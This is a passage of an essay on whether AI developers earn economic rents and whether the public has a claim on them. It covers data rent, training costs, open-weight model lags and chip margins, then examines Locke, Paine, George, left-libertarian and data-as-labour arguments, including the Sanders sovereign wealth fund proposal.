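When two firms make the same product and the one with less data sets the price, the other earns what the paper calls differential data rent, equal to β(D_A^γ − D_B^γ) × *v*. Suppose both firms pay wages (*v*) of 40, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.5. If firm A has 100 units of data and firm B has 25, data adds 1.0 to A's ratio and 0.5 to B's, so A's rent is 0.5 × 40 = 20. Absolute data rent is what even the firm with the least data must pay to whoever controls data that every firm needs. The paper defines it but leaves it out of most of the analysis.

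The model's main result is that sharing data can reduce rent while raising productivity. If A and B pool everything, each has 125 units and a ratio about 1.12 higher than it would be without data. Both are more productive than before, and the differential rent is zero. If each gets access to half of the other's data, A's rent falls from 20 to about 8. Privacy rules, by contrast, reduce both rent and productivity. Mohades and Savona use this to explain findings that online activity fell by about 12% and market concentration rose by 17% under the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. They argue that the law made data scarcer without giving smaller firms access to any.

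The formula is consistent with the free-input result, since two firms with the same data earn no differential rent. Much of the case for sharing follows from the model's assumptions, which weakens it. In the model, the total amount of data stays the same however much firms must share, but a firm that had to hand its records to rivals might well collect fewer. The GDPR figures can't test the model because it was calibrated to them. Data also helps firms in this model mainly by letting managers monitor and schedule their workers more tightly, which describes a warehouse or a delivery app much better than a language model.

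### What training costs do to competition

Most of the cost of 50 in the two-developer example is training, which a developer pays for before its first sale, although the example treated the whole cost as arising with each sale. Suppose training costs 40 and serving the customers costs 10. Once both developers have trained their models, each would rather sell at 11 than not sell, so the price falls towards 10 and neither recovers its 40. A developer that expects this may never enter the market. The single seller that remains can charge almost 100 and keep almost 50. It earns this rent because the market is too small to pay for two training runs, even though the data is still free to everybody.

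Korinek and Vipra think this could happen to AI. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled each year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and they can't say whether it or the spending will grow faster. They also compare AI with the early internet platforms, where many firms accepted years of losses, hoping to be the one that survived. A race like that can use up the rent before anyone collects it. If five firms each spend 10 to win a monopoly worth 50, the winner looks very profitable even though the five together have gained nothing.

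Korinek and Vipra found little sign of a monopoly when they looked at the market in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier, but 14 companies had since made better ones. On a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers, the top model's expected win rate was 52% against the second and 57% against the fifth. OpenAI had cut its price per unit of output by 92% in under 18 months. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to what Bertrand competition predicts.

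That two-year-old evidence describes a much smaller industry. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate of $3 billion for all generative AI in 2023, which is less than Anthropic took in every three weeks, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. Newer evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### How closely open-weight models follow

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. The best overall, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier open-weight releases that Raschka lists were two to six months behind on the day they came out, so the lag hasn't changed much since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group,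 puts the average lag for 2026 at four months on its own index.

The measured lag depends on the tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, used different tests and concluded that the same model was the first open one to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old by then. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

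Open models limit what a developer can charge even when they lag by six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a standard index, at 30% of the price. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a resulting pattern in which people pay for the most capable model, the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it, and by then the closed models can do something more valuable. A leading developer is therefore a bit like a drug company whose patents last three to six months. It can earn a good premium, but it has to keep paying for new models to sustain it, so much of the premium is quasi-rent.

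Freely released models limit what closed developers can charge only as long as firms have reasons to keep releasing them. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta released its first Llama model openly because the model was too weak to sell, and that Meta earned its money from advertising anyway.

### What is scarce

If the data is free and rivals are only a few months behind, lasting rent has to come from something else in the supply chain.

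| Scarce thing | Who gets the extra income | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and its main suppliers | Rival chips, new factories |
| Sites with power | Landowners, data-centre and power companies | More grid connections |
| Talent | Researchers | More trained researchers |
| Secret methods | The developer that has them | Leaks and rediscovery |
| Exclusive usage data | Developers and platforms | Sharing, or diminishing returns |
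| Scale and distribution | The largest developers, owners of popular software | Easier switching |
| Legal privilege | Whoever the law protects | A change in the law |

Chips are the clearest case. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024, and several companies that make the chips or the factory equipment are also near-monopolists. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia kept about $73 billion of its $130 billion revenue as net profit, a margin no AI developer has come near. Some of that profit is a reward for risky investments Nvidia made long before the boom, and some reflects a shortage that new factories will ease. The economist Alfred Marshall coined "quasi-rent" for this second kind of income, which comes from equipment whose supply is fixed only in the short term. Google already trains its models on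 chips it designed, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing their own.

Sites are closest to what George had in mind. Two otherwise identical fields can differ enormously in value if one can get a large grid connection now and the other has to wait years for it, even though the owner of the first field did not build the grid.

Talent also generates rent, but this goes to researchers rather than to the developers that employ them. A good researcher takes years to train, and a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire people away from a market leader. Some of the pay that a developer records as a cost is therefore rent collected by its staff.

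Better methods may matter as much as more chips. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that many recent gains in models' capabilities came from better algorithms, not just more computing. Algorithmic progress in this sense usually includes better data preparation, so his claim need not conflict with Patel and Han. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. McCandlish still considers computing an important foundation for AI research.

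If that is right, buying the most chips isn't enough to lead. A developer with a better method gets more out of each chip and keeps the difference until rivals work out the method or hire somebody who knows it. The three-to-six-month lag suggests rivals catch up quickly. McCandlish's claim calls for some caution because it describes Anthropic's own advantage and came a couple of weeks after the company had sold shares to the public.

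Exclusive usage data is the only item on the list that connects rent to what the public contributed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which open-weight developers mostly never see. Google, Meta and xAI also have posts, videos or messages from their own platforms. How much rent this produces is uncertain. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that user data was not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a developer with less data can catch up if extra data loses its value quickly enough. Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?* treats the data a model learns from and the data a customer feeds it for a particular task as separate markets. A hospital's records are valuable mostly in the second market, where the hospital, not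 the developer, holds them.

Distribution favours companies that already have customers. Google and Microsoft can put AI into office software that people use every day, and most users don't shop around. Flat monthly subscriptions add to this advantage, because few people want to pay for two.

Governments can create rent by law. New York limited the number of taxis by requiring a medallion, and at the peak a medallion sold for more than $1 million. A licence to train advanced models could become valuable in the same way if only a few firms got one, even if there were good safety reasons for requiring it. Trade rules can have a similar effect. If the United States barred its companies from using Chinese models, the best open model they could use would lag the closed models by 177 days instead of 93, by Raschka's figures, and closed developers could charge more without improving anything.

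### What developers' margins show

A developer that collected a lot of rent would normally have high margins. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, which excludes share-based pay. That is respectable but far below Nvidia's margin. OpenAI did much worse in 2025, with $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

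Margins can change quickly. Anthropic earned about 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Computing bought at short notice then led to a loss in the third quarter. In Ricardo's terms, Anthropic was like a tenant farmer who had a good harvest, needed more land at once, and paid the landlord for it.

A developer can have low margins and still earn rent. Developers record the training of the next model as a cost, though it is really an investment, and even a firm with plenty of rent could spend all of it that way. Anthropic has also committed a large part of its future income to suppliers, since it can't cancel about 70%, by value, of the computing contracts that Tully counted in late October. The suppliers get paid even if revenue disappoints, leaving shareholders to bear the loss, but Anthropic keeps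 the difference if revenue grows faster than expected.

Investors expect the second outcome. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October, and Tully reported that it expected about $100 billion more from its share sale. After its first day of trading, the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion more than those two sums combined. Investors would pay that much only if they thought the company would earn far more than a normal return for many years.

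Some of the $1.5 trillion is quasi-rent, a return on the risk that early investors took. They could easily have backed Inflection AI instead, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Some of it may be a bet on a lead that rivals can't close. Korinek and Vipra describe how a developer with the best private models could use them to build the next ones faster, extending its lead each time, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, this is the company's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic could earn more monopoly rent than any company has before, and competition would no longer pass the value of open data on to users.

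## The argument from common ownership

Even if AI developers earn large economic rents, the public doesn't automatically have a right to them. One possible reason is that the developers took something that belonged to everybody. That argument has four premises:

1. Some resource belongs to everybody, so nobody may simply keep it.
2. AI developers have taken that resource into private use.
3. This leaves other people with less than their due.
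4. Anyone who leaves others with less than their due must make up the difference.

If all four premises hold, developers owe money to everybody, including people who never wrote anything online, whereas claims based on contribution cover only contributors. Philosophers developed the premises for land, and whether they carry over to AI depends on what the shared resource is, which could be training data or people's ability to earn a living by thinking.

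### Locke's proviso

The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), started from the belief that God gave the earth to everyone in common. This made it hard to explain how anyone could own even an apple, and people who waited for everyone's consent would starve. Locke answered that people own themselves and their labour. Someone who picks an apple has mixed their labour with a common thing and may keep it, at least if there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

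Locke thought the condition that enough and as good be left for others was easy to meet while land was plentiful, just as nobody can complain when someone else takes a long drink from a river. He argued that enclosing land could even help other people, because if ten enclosed acres yield as much as a hundred uncultivated ones, a farmer who encloses ten in effect gives ninety back. He also claimed that a day labourer in England ate and dressed better than a king in America, where land was abundant but, in his view, barely improved.

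Locke had a stricter rule for English village commons. The villagers held them by agreement, under the law of the land, so nobody could fence off any part without the other commoners' consent.

### Paine's ground rent

Paine, in *Agrarian Justice*, thought farming had raised the value of the earth tenfold, and he did not want to give the land back to hunters. Nobody could physically separate the farmers' improvements from the soil, so he wanted landowners to keep the land and pay the community a "ground-rent".

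Paine estimated that England's property was worth about £1,300 million and that one-thirtieth of it, £43.3 million, passed to heirs each year. He proposed to take 10% of what went to direct heirs and about 20% of what went to more distant relatives and strangers, which would raise £5.67 million. That would cover £10 a year for 400,000 people over 50 and £15 each for 90,000 people turning 21, with £316,666 left for younger people who were blind or disabled. A young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres.

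Paine considered the payments a right, not charity, so he proposed making them to rich and poor alike. His plan combines two principles that can give different results. One is that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation, which would justify paying only those who are worse off. The other is that everybody has an equal share in the earth, which would justify paying everybody.

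Paine also proposed taxing money and goods, for a separate reason. He argued that nobody could get rich alone on an island, so everyone with a fortune owes part of it to society. This argument applies to AI developers even if training data is not a commons, but it applies equally to any other wealthy business, such as a supermarket chain.

### George on land, books and inventions

Henry George agreed with Locke that people own what they make, but concluded that nobody can own land, because nobody made it. A house belongs to its builder, or to whoever bought it from the builder, but the plot belongs equally to everyone, including people not yet born. In *Progress and Poverty*, George compared landowners to the first guest at a banquet, who has no right to turn the other guests away. He would have let landowners keep their titles as long as the state taxed away the rent. Schwartz writes in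 *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* that George wanted common ownership of land because he held private property sacred.

George at first treated copyrights and patents alike, as rewards for mental labour, but changed his mind in 1888. He explains in *On Patents and Copyrights* that copyright protects only the labour in one particular book or picture, and anyone may use the facts and ideas in it or make something similar. A patent stops people from using an idea even if they thought of it independently, so he considered patents unjust and copyright just.

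C4SIF's *Henry George on Intellectual Property and Copyright* (2015) notes that the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard praised this distinction, but rejects the distinction because it depends on the theory that labour creates ownership. George's case against landlords depends on the same theory, so rejecting the theory would undermine that case too.

George's view undermines a general public claim on AI wealth in two ways. The text of a novel belongs to the novelist, so the public can't charge rent for it. The facts and ideas in the novel are free to everybody, so a developer that extracts them owes nothing. A model that reproduces whole chapters would violate George's rule, but the rule may not cover copies that a developer makes only for training, since George was thinking of printed books.

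Schwartz writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also drew on George in 2021 when he proposed a universal dividend funded by taxes on land and large firms. George's reasoning supports the land tax, but it supports the tax on firms only if their profits also come from something nobody made.

### Left-libertarianism

Left-libertarians are the modern philosophers closest to George. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka hold both that people fully own themselves and that natural resources belong to everybody in some egalitarian way. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) accepted self-ownership but thought the proviso required much less. In his view, someone may take an unowned thing as long as people who can no longer use it end up no worse off, and compensating them is enough to ensure that.

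Suppose Ann and Ben each catch fish worth 10 a year from a lake that nobody owns. Ann then claims the whole lake, which would rent for 60 a year at auction.

| View | What Ann owes Ben each year |
|---|---|
| Nozick: Ben must be no worse off | 10 |
| George and Steiner: an equal share of the lake's value | 30 |
| Otsuka: an equally good opportunity in life | More than 30 if Ben is, for example, disabled |

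In *Left-Libertarianism*, Vallentyne (2012) prefers equal opportunity. Ann didn't create the lake, so claiming it first is no reason for her to keep nearly everything it yields. He also thinks the proviso applies continuously, so a division that was fair at first may become unfair if more people arrive or somebody discovers oil.

The argument from common ownership is hard to apply to training data because its definition of a natural resource excludes anything a human being has transformed. That definition excludes novels and software for the same reason it excludes chairs.

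### Vipra's argument about intellectual capacity

In 2024 Jai Vipra, a co-author of *Concentrating Intelligence*, avoided this problem by choosing a different resource. Vipra argued that AI encloses "economically relevant intellectual capacity", meaning people's ability to use their minds and earn money from it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that developers are right about what AI will be able to do. It will then perform most intellectual work more cheaply than people can.
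2. Too few new jobs will appear, so most people will have no way to sell intellectual work.
3. The capacity to earn by thinking is a commons, because society produces it and the economy governs its use.
4. By automating the work, AI developers take this capacity into private hands, as landowners did with common land.
5. Nobody can undo AI, any more than Paine could undo farming, so its owners should pay a rent that funds a basic income for everybody.

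Vipra compares this with the enclosure of English common land, when landowners, with Parliament's support, fenced off fields in which villagers had rights. Landowners enclosed nearly 9% of England's land between 1793 and 1815 alone.

| | English enclosures | AI, in Vipra's account |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Some gains, perhaps 3–4% at most | Probably large gains |
| What people lose | Legal rights to farm, graze and gather | The practical ability to earn from their intellect, and their data |
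| Arrangement before | Private and common rights mixed | Anyone may think, but the proceeds are private |
| Effect on the losers | Widespread poverty | Probably the same, since developers pay no compensation |
| New work | Factory jobs | No equivalent |

The last row is the most worrying because the English villagers who lost their land could still sell their labour, whereas Vipra expects automation to leave many people with nothing to sell.

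Vipra introduces data only at the end of the argument, as the basis for a proposed charge per gigabyte of training data. Vipra prefers data to computing power for this purpose because nearly everyone produces data, while a few firms in a few countries make the chips. Nobody can work out what one person's data is worth, and models generally improve with more varied data, so Vipra treats data as a rough proxy for a capacity that everyone shares.

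Vipra acknowledges several limits. Data doesn't correspond exactly to intellectual capacity, and the proxy could fail if developers learn to train with much less data. The argument doesn't settle the rate of the charge or how countries would share the money, and a worldwide scheme might encourage excessive data collection. Vipra calls the charge a second-best solution. Vipra also doubted some claims about AI's abilities but wanted to see what would follow if they were true.

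### Whether the resource belonged to everybody

Locke's and George's reasoning implies that training data belongs to the individuals who made it. Goetze (2024) concludes in *AI Art is Theft* that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. If that is right, the victims are the artists, and a payment to the whole population would give most of the money to people who had lost nothing.

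Abandoned property is a partial exception. Vallentyne notes that almost all libertarians would return it to the commons, and one could argue that novels out of copyright and long-forgotten forum posts belong there too. That argument covers only part of the training data and leaves out the recent books and journalism that people argue about most.

Lamchek (2025), in *Human rights and taxation in the digital economy*, proposes science as another shared resource. Replying to Vipra, Lamchek objects that data has no value until somebody works on it, and that the algorithms and computers needed for this rest on generations of scientific work, much of it publicly funded. Lamchek calls this work the heritage of humanity and wants firms to pay rent on it as well as on data. Science is easier to see as common property than a living author's novel is. But scientific knowledge is common mainly in the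 sense that everyone may use it, and if using it creates a debt, then every firm that uses statistics has that debt too.

Vipra's choice of resource raises a different problem, because left-libertarians hold that people fully own themselves, and Vallentyne takes this to include their minds. If the capacity to earn by thinking belonged to humanity, the public would have a claim on every surgeon's salary, even without AI. Steiner comes closest to accepting this. According to Vallentyne and colleagues, he counts the genetic information people are born with as a natural resource, so people with lucky genes may owe something to others.

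Vipra also says that this capacity became a commons only when AI made enclosing it possible. That makes the claim of enclosure look circular, because on this account nobody had reason to call the capacity common property before AI developers supposedly took it.

If the resource belongs to everybody, it belongs to foreigners too. People all over the world wrote the training data, and Vallentyne sees no reason to divide the value of natural resources within one country only. A fund like the one Sanders proposes would pay Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Common ownership by humanity is therefore not a good reason for such a fund, though American voters may have other good reasons to want it.

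### Whether training takes anything away

In Locke's terms, a developer that copies a web page is like someone who drinks from a river, because the whole page is still there for everyone else. Locke's stricter rule about village commons also gives the public's claim little support. It might cover Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's contributors have already agreed to a licence that allows anyone to copy their work.

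Some losses are real, such as the load on Wikimedia's servers and the drop in questions on Stack Overflow. Latecomers may also have a complaint, since many sites restricted access after the first developers had copied them. If the proviso applies continuously, as Vallentyne thinks, the early copiers may no longer be leaving "as good" for others. But the people who lose out are mostly researchers and rival developers, and giving them access to the data would help them more than sending everybody a cheque.

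Supporters of Vipra's view can reply that people lose the market value of their skills, even if the text remains available. That loss can be severe, but it isn't obvious that anyone owns the market value of a skill. A Portuguese translator can charge a lot partly because few of their neighbours speak Portuguese. If the government taught all the neighbours Portuguese, the translator would lose income, but the government wouldn't have taken anything the translator owned.

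Nozick explicitly excludes this kind of loss. Someone who uses unowned materials to make what another person sells, and so competes with them, doesn't breach the proviso. Neither does a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals, even if the researcher will sell it only on their own terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. An AI developer that trains on open text looks a lot like that researcher.

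The enclosure of common land stopped villagers from using it. Translators can still translate and offer their work for sale, but AI reduces the number of people willing to pay for it. This difference doesn't make the translators' loss any smaller, but it makes "enclosure" a misleading word for it.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether people are worse off depends on what their situation is compared with. Nozick raised this problem when he asked "no worse off than they would be how?", but he left it for further work. Suppose a translator and a nurse each earned 50,000 a year before AI. The translator now earns 30,000, the nurse still earns 50,000, and both get free or cheap AI services worth 2,000 a year to them.

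| Compared with | Translator | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 18,000 worse off | 2,000 better off |
| A world without private property | Much better off | Much better off |
| Life before civilisation | Much better off | Much better off |
| An equal share of a common resource | Due the same as the nurse | Due the same as the translator |

Only the last row could justify paying everybody, and it requires a resource that really was common. The first row supports paying the translator, provided one also rejects Nozick's view that competition doesn't count. Nozick would pay no more than the net loss. The French socialist Charles Fourier thought society owed people a guaranteed minimum because civilisation had ended their freedom to hunt and gather. Nozick replied in a note that society would owe this only to people for whom civilisation was a net loss.

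The standard in the middle rows is very low, since even people AI has made poor may be better off than hunter-gatherers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, Nozick sometimes used the comparison with a world without private property, although it doesn't fit his theory. He judged each act of taking separately, so the benefits of private property as a whole can't excuse a particular act that harms somebody.

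### A library reader and a licensed model

Two imaginary cases help to separate the use of data from the displacement of workers.

In the first, somebody spends ten years reading in a public library, uses what they learned to start a company, and becomes a billionaire. The company couldn't have existed without the library, but the other visitors can still read everything they could before. Hardly anyone would say that the founder owes them a share of the company, beyond ordinary taxes and the cost of any damaged books.

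Copying a million books takes no more off a library's shelves than reading one, even if an AI developer does it at a speed no reader could match. Scale matters if the copying overloads the library, or if the resulting company puts the other visitors out of work. In the second case, many people would think the founder owed something because others had lost their livelihoods, even though the founder used exactly the same books.

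In the second case, a developer trains a model only on works it has licensed from their authors at a fair price. The model is as good as one trained on a web crawl, and it displaces the same translators. The developer has taken nobody's data without permission, but a translator who sold it nothing is as badly off as if the model had been trained on a web crawl.

Anyone convinced by Vipra's argument should find it equally convincing here. Vipra recognises this, noting that AI firms might pay copyright holders and keep enclosing people's intellectual capacity. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, also treats the displacement of creative workers as an ethical problem that copyright alone can't capture.

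The one remaining objection to the licences concerns their combined effect. Nozick imagines a buyer who secretly offers to buy a substance from all its owners at once. Each owner sells, expecting to be able to buy more from the others, and the buyer ends up with all of it. Purchases that would be harmless separately can therefore breach the proviso together. Authors might similarly license their work cheaply because each thinks that one book makes no difference. But the authors keep their books and skills, so the licensee doesn't end up with the whole supply as Nozick's buyer does.

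The public's claim therefore rests mostly on displacement and very little on data. How a developer got its data still matters to the people who made it, but that gives a claim only to them, not to the whole public. Supporters of the public's claim also have to explain why displacement by AI creates a debt when displacement by power looms or cheap imports usually doesn't, and why people who kept their jobs should get a share.

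The very broad automation that Vipra assumes would answer both objections. If nearly everybody lost the ability to earn, the people harmed would be the public, and they would have no other occupation to move into. Models have become much more capable since 2024, but most adults still live on their own wages or a relative's. The argument therefore supports preparing a payment much more strongly than it shows that developers owe one now.

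### If wages disappeared

A world without wages would also weaken the usual defence of private land. Locke could say that enclosure left landless people well provided for because an English labourer could buy food and clothes with a day's wages. If nobody would pay for the labourer's work, he would still be excluded from the land but would no longer have wages to compensate for it.

A collapse in wages resembles one of the few situations in which Nozick thought the proviso would apply. In his example, the owner of a water hole in a desert may no longer charge whatever they like once all the others dry up, even though they didn't cause the drought. Similarly, people without wages would still need food, housing and energy, all of which depend on natural resources that other people own. Vallentyne's continuing proviso would probably not be met either. His examples of what can upset a fair division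 are new people and new oil, but a collapse in wages could upset it just as badly.

This claim would not require proof that training data was common property. It would apply to everyone who owns land, minerals or sites with power, in proportion to what they own. AI developers would owe rent on the land under their data centres, and landowners with no connection to AI would owe rent on their land too. That is much closer to George's land tax than to a charge on training data.

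## The argument from contribution

People could also have a claim on AI profits because they helped to make the models, as a songwriter has a claim on the sales of a record. This argument avoids the main difficulty in extending Paine and George to data, because it doesn't require a resource that nobody made. It has two versions. The inheritance version bases the claim on knowledge left by past generations, on which almost all production depends. The labour version bases it on work that living people did and that developers used without paying for it. The two versions support different payments to different people, though politicians often treat them as one argument.

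### Inherited knowledge

In a 2000 essay supporting a basic income, Herbert Simon, an economist who also co-wrote one of the first AI programs, estimated that "social capital" produces at least about 90% of income in a country like the United States. By social capital he meant mostly stored knowledge, including the skills of running organisations and governments. He based the estimate on the enormous gap in average income between rich and poor countries, which he attributed to social capital because laziness doesn't explain it.

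Simon thought this could justify a flat income tax of 90%, "to return that wealth to its real owners", but he thought 70% would be enough. Half of the revenue would pay for all existing government programmes, and the other half would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their income, three times the share he guessed they had earned.

Alperovitz and Daly's *Unjust Deserts* (2008) is the fullest statement of the inheritance version. In *The Undeserving Rich*, a summary of the book in Dollars & Sense, they point out that Americans produce about 15 times as much per hour as in 1870, although they probably work no harder. On that reckoning, about 93% of what a worker now produces comes from something other than the worker's effort. They also cite the economists Robert Solow, who calculated in 1957 that "technical change" accounted for nearly 90% of American productivity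 growth between 1909 and 1949, and William Baumol, who attributed nearly 90% of current output to innovation since 1870.

These figures don't all measure inheritance. Solow's figure is the growth left after he subtracted the effect of extra capital, so it includes better schooling and anything else he hadn't counted. People alive at the time also made much of that progress.

Simon's estimate fits AI even less well, because his method measures the value of what rich countries have and poor countries lack. A physics textbook is as accurate in Malawi as in Switzerland, and so is most of the web. The gap in incomes must come from things that are harder to copy, such as reliable courts, good schools and well-run companies. AI developers benefit from those things but don't use them as training data.

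Alperovitz and Daly also make an argument that doesn't depend on percentages. Inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time because they start from the same knowledge, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and as Alexander Graham Bell, Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci did with the telephone. The winner may have added only a short head start. This describes AI developers rather well, since open-weight models have mostly matched the best closed ones within two to six months. But by the same reasoning, individual contributors to the training data have an even weaker claim, because today's models would be about as good and would have been released just as soon if one novelist had never written anything.

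### Unpaid work

The labour version is more specific. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Weyl and Lanier co-wrote, argues that technology firms should treat data at least partly as the work of the people who produced it, rather than as capital the firms created by watching them. It describes the largest firms as monopsonists, buyers so dominant that they can hold down the price, and says they have come to regard data as free. It suggests that competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could push the price up. Eric Posner and Weyl made the same case in *Radical Markets* (2018), comparing data work with housework, which economies have also depended on and taken for granted.

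Part of the 2018 case concerns the future. People who aren't paid for good data have little reason to supply it, and they fear automation more if they expect none of the income from it. A wage for data could help with both problems, even if nobody were owed money for data they had already supplied.

Lanier has since applied the idea to language models. In UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he describes a large model as a collaboration among the people whose text and images went into it, and suggests calculating which of those inputs most influenced a given answer. According to TechCentral.ie, he also compares a model to Wikipedia, but with far less voluntary contributions and far less visible contributors.

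"Labour" describes some contributions much better than others. Writing a novel is work by anyone's standards, but few people would say they were working for Google when they clicked on a search result. A different reason to treat the click like labour is that the person clicking has no bargaining power. Google loses almost nothing if one user leaves, just as a large factory loses little if one worker quits. That is a good reason to let people bargain as a group, but it doesn't show that any of them has earned a particular sum.

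The total amount of unpaid work is large. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that producing the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training them. For example, the *K2-Horizon* models learned from about 9 trillion words, excluding synthetic data. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour for $10 an hour, that much text would cost roughly $90 billion, more than twice what Anthropic spent in total in the first nine months of 2026.

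But that is the price of commissioning the text from scratch. Most of it already existed, and newspapers, universities and other employers had paid for much of it. The writers would probably have charged much less for permission to train on it.

### Both versions in the Sanders bill

Sanders uses both versions within two paragraphs of his op-ed. He first gives the inheritance version, describing AI as built on books, songs, research and ideas "spanning generations". He then gives the labour version, writing that the work of millions of writers, artists, teachers and others "has essentially been stolen". He combines the two in one sentence of his Senate office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, where he says that AI rests on both humanity's "collective knowledge" and creative work by tens of millions of people.

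The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes Sam Altman as saying that models were trained on the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". The quote is useful to Sanders because it comes from the head of OpenAI, but Altman concedes only where the data came from. Acknowledging a contribution does not by itself create a duty to pay for it, just as a novelist can thank their teachers without owing them royalties.

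The theft and inheritance versions of the argument don't fit together as well as the op-ed suggests. If developers stole from writers and artists, they should repay them. But it is hard to see how using the knowledge was theft if it was everyone's inheritance. Sanders writes that "it's time for us to reclaim it", as if the public were the victim, and the bill would fund direct payments to everyone in America. A novelist with twelve books in the training data would get the same cheque as a neighbour who has never posted anything. Only the inheritance version could justify paying everyone, although the charge of theft makes the bill sound urgent.

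The left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2026) restates the rationale as compensating the people who produced the content, to avoid windfall gains for AI companies. This adds the claim that AI companies earn rent from the content. But as the example of two developers with the same text showed, data can be essential to a product without producing a lasting windfall for the firms that use it.

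### Why being necessary doesn't fix a share

According to a proposal for an AI tax at LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, the public is entitled to co-own AI firms because "without training on troves of our data, the models are worthless". This is true, but they would also be worthless without chips, electricity or researchers. Being indispensable can't be enough to entitle an input to half of the company, because more than two inputs are indispensable.

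John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought that when two things are both necessary to make a product, it is meaningless to ask how much of it comes from each. He compared this to asking which blade of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting. Simon's 90% has this problem. Suppose a worker can produce 10 without modern knowledge and 100 with it, while the knowledge produces nothing if nobody uses it. Removing the knowledge lowers output by 90 and removing the worker lowers it by 100, so the two contributions add up to 190 out of a total of 100. Simon got his figure by doing only the first subtraction.

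Alperovitz and Daly note that Mill still wanted society to reclaim wealth "created by circumstances", so one can support a public share without being able to calculate it. The prices AI developers pay are no better guide to contribution. Nvidia can charge a lot because it can refuse to deliver. People whose writing was on open web pages mostly had no way to refuse, so they got nothing. This reflects their bargaining position and the low cost of copying, and doesn't show that their writing was worthless to the developers.

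### Gifts, wages and consent

Many contributors gave their work away or got something for it. Wikipedia's editors chose a licence that lets anyone copy their articles, even for profit. Newspapers paid their reporters. People who posted on social networks got to use the networks. People who exchanged personal data for ten years of free email also received something of value, although they might have asked for more had they been better informed.

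Inherited knowledge raises a similar problem. Alperovitz and Daly call it "the generous and unearned gift of the past", but a gift doesn't usually create a debt to its other recipients. If a grandmother leaves the same recipe to two grandchildren and one of them opens a successful restaurant, the other still has the recipe and can't demand half of the takings. In *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, Sternberg (2010) accuses Alperovitz and Daly of confusion about gifts, causality and rights, and of greatly undervaluing individual intellectual work.

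Supporters of the labour version can reply that contributors never agreed to this use. Somebody who answered programming questions in 2012 meant to help other programmers and could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT. Likewise, people who donate old family photographs to a local museum can reasonably complain if it sells them to an advertising agency. This is a good reply for authors who reserved their rights, or whose platform changed its terms after they had posted. It works less well for people who chose a licence that allows any use, and for anyone posting in 2026, who probably knows that developers may train on the post.

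A lack of consent also calls for compensating the particular authors whose permission was needed. A developer that didn't ask owes them damages or a licence fee, which is roughly how copyright settlements work. American courts can also award a copyright owner the infringer's profits, but only the part attributable to the infringement, which again raises Mill's problem of dividing credit for a joint product. These remedies give nothing to people whose work the developer never used.

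### Why single out AI

The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) makes the most obvious objection to the inheritance version. It argues that everything people create draws on earlier human knowledge, including Sanders's three houses, but "it doesn't mean we can just take one." A dentist would earn very little without anatomy, anaesthetics and X-rays, which other people discovered, so if dependence on inherited knowledge creates a debt, dentists owe most of their income too.

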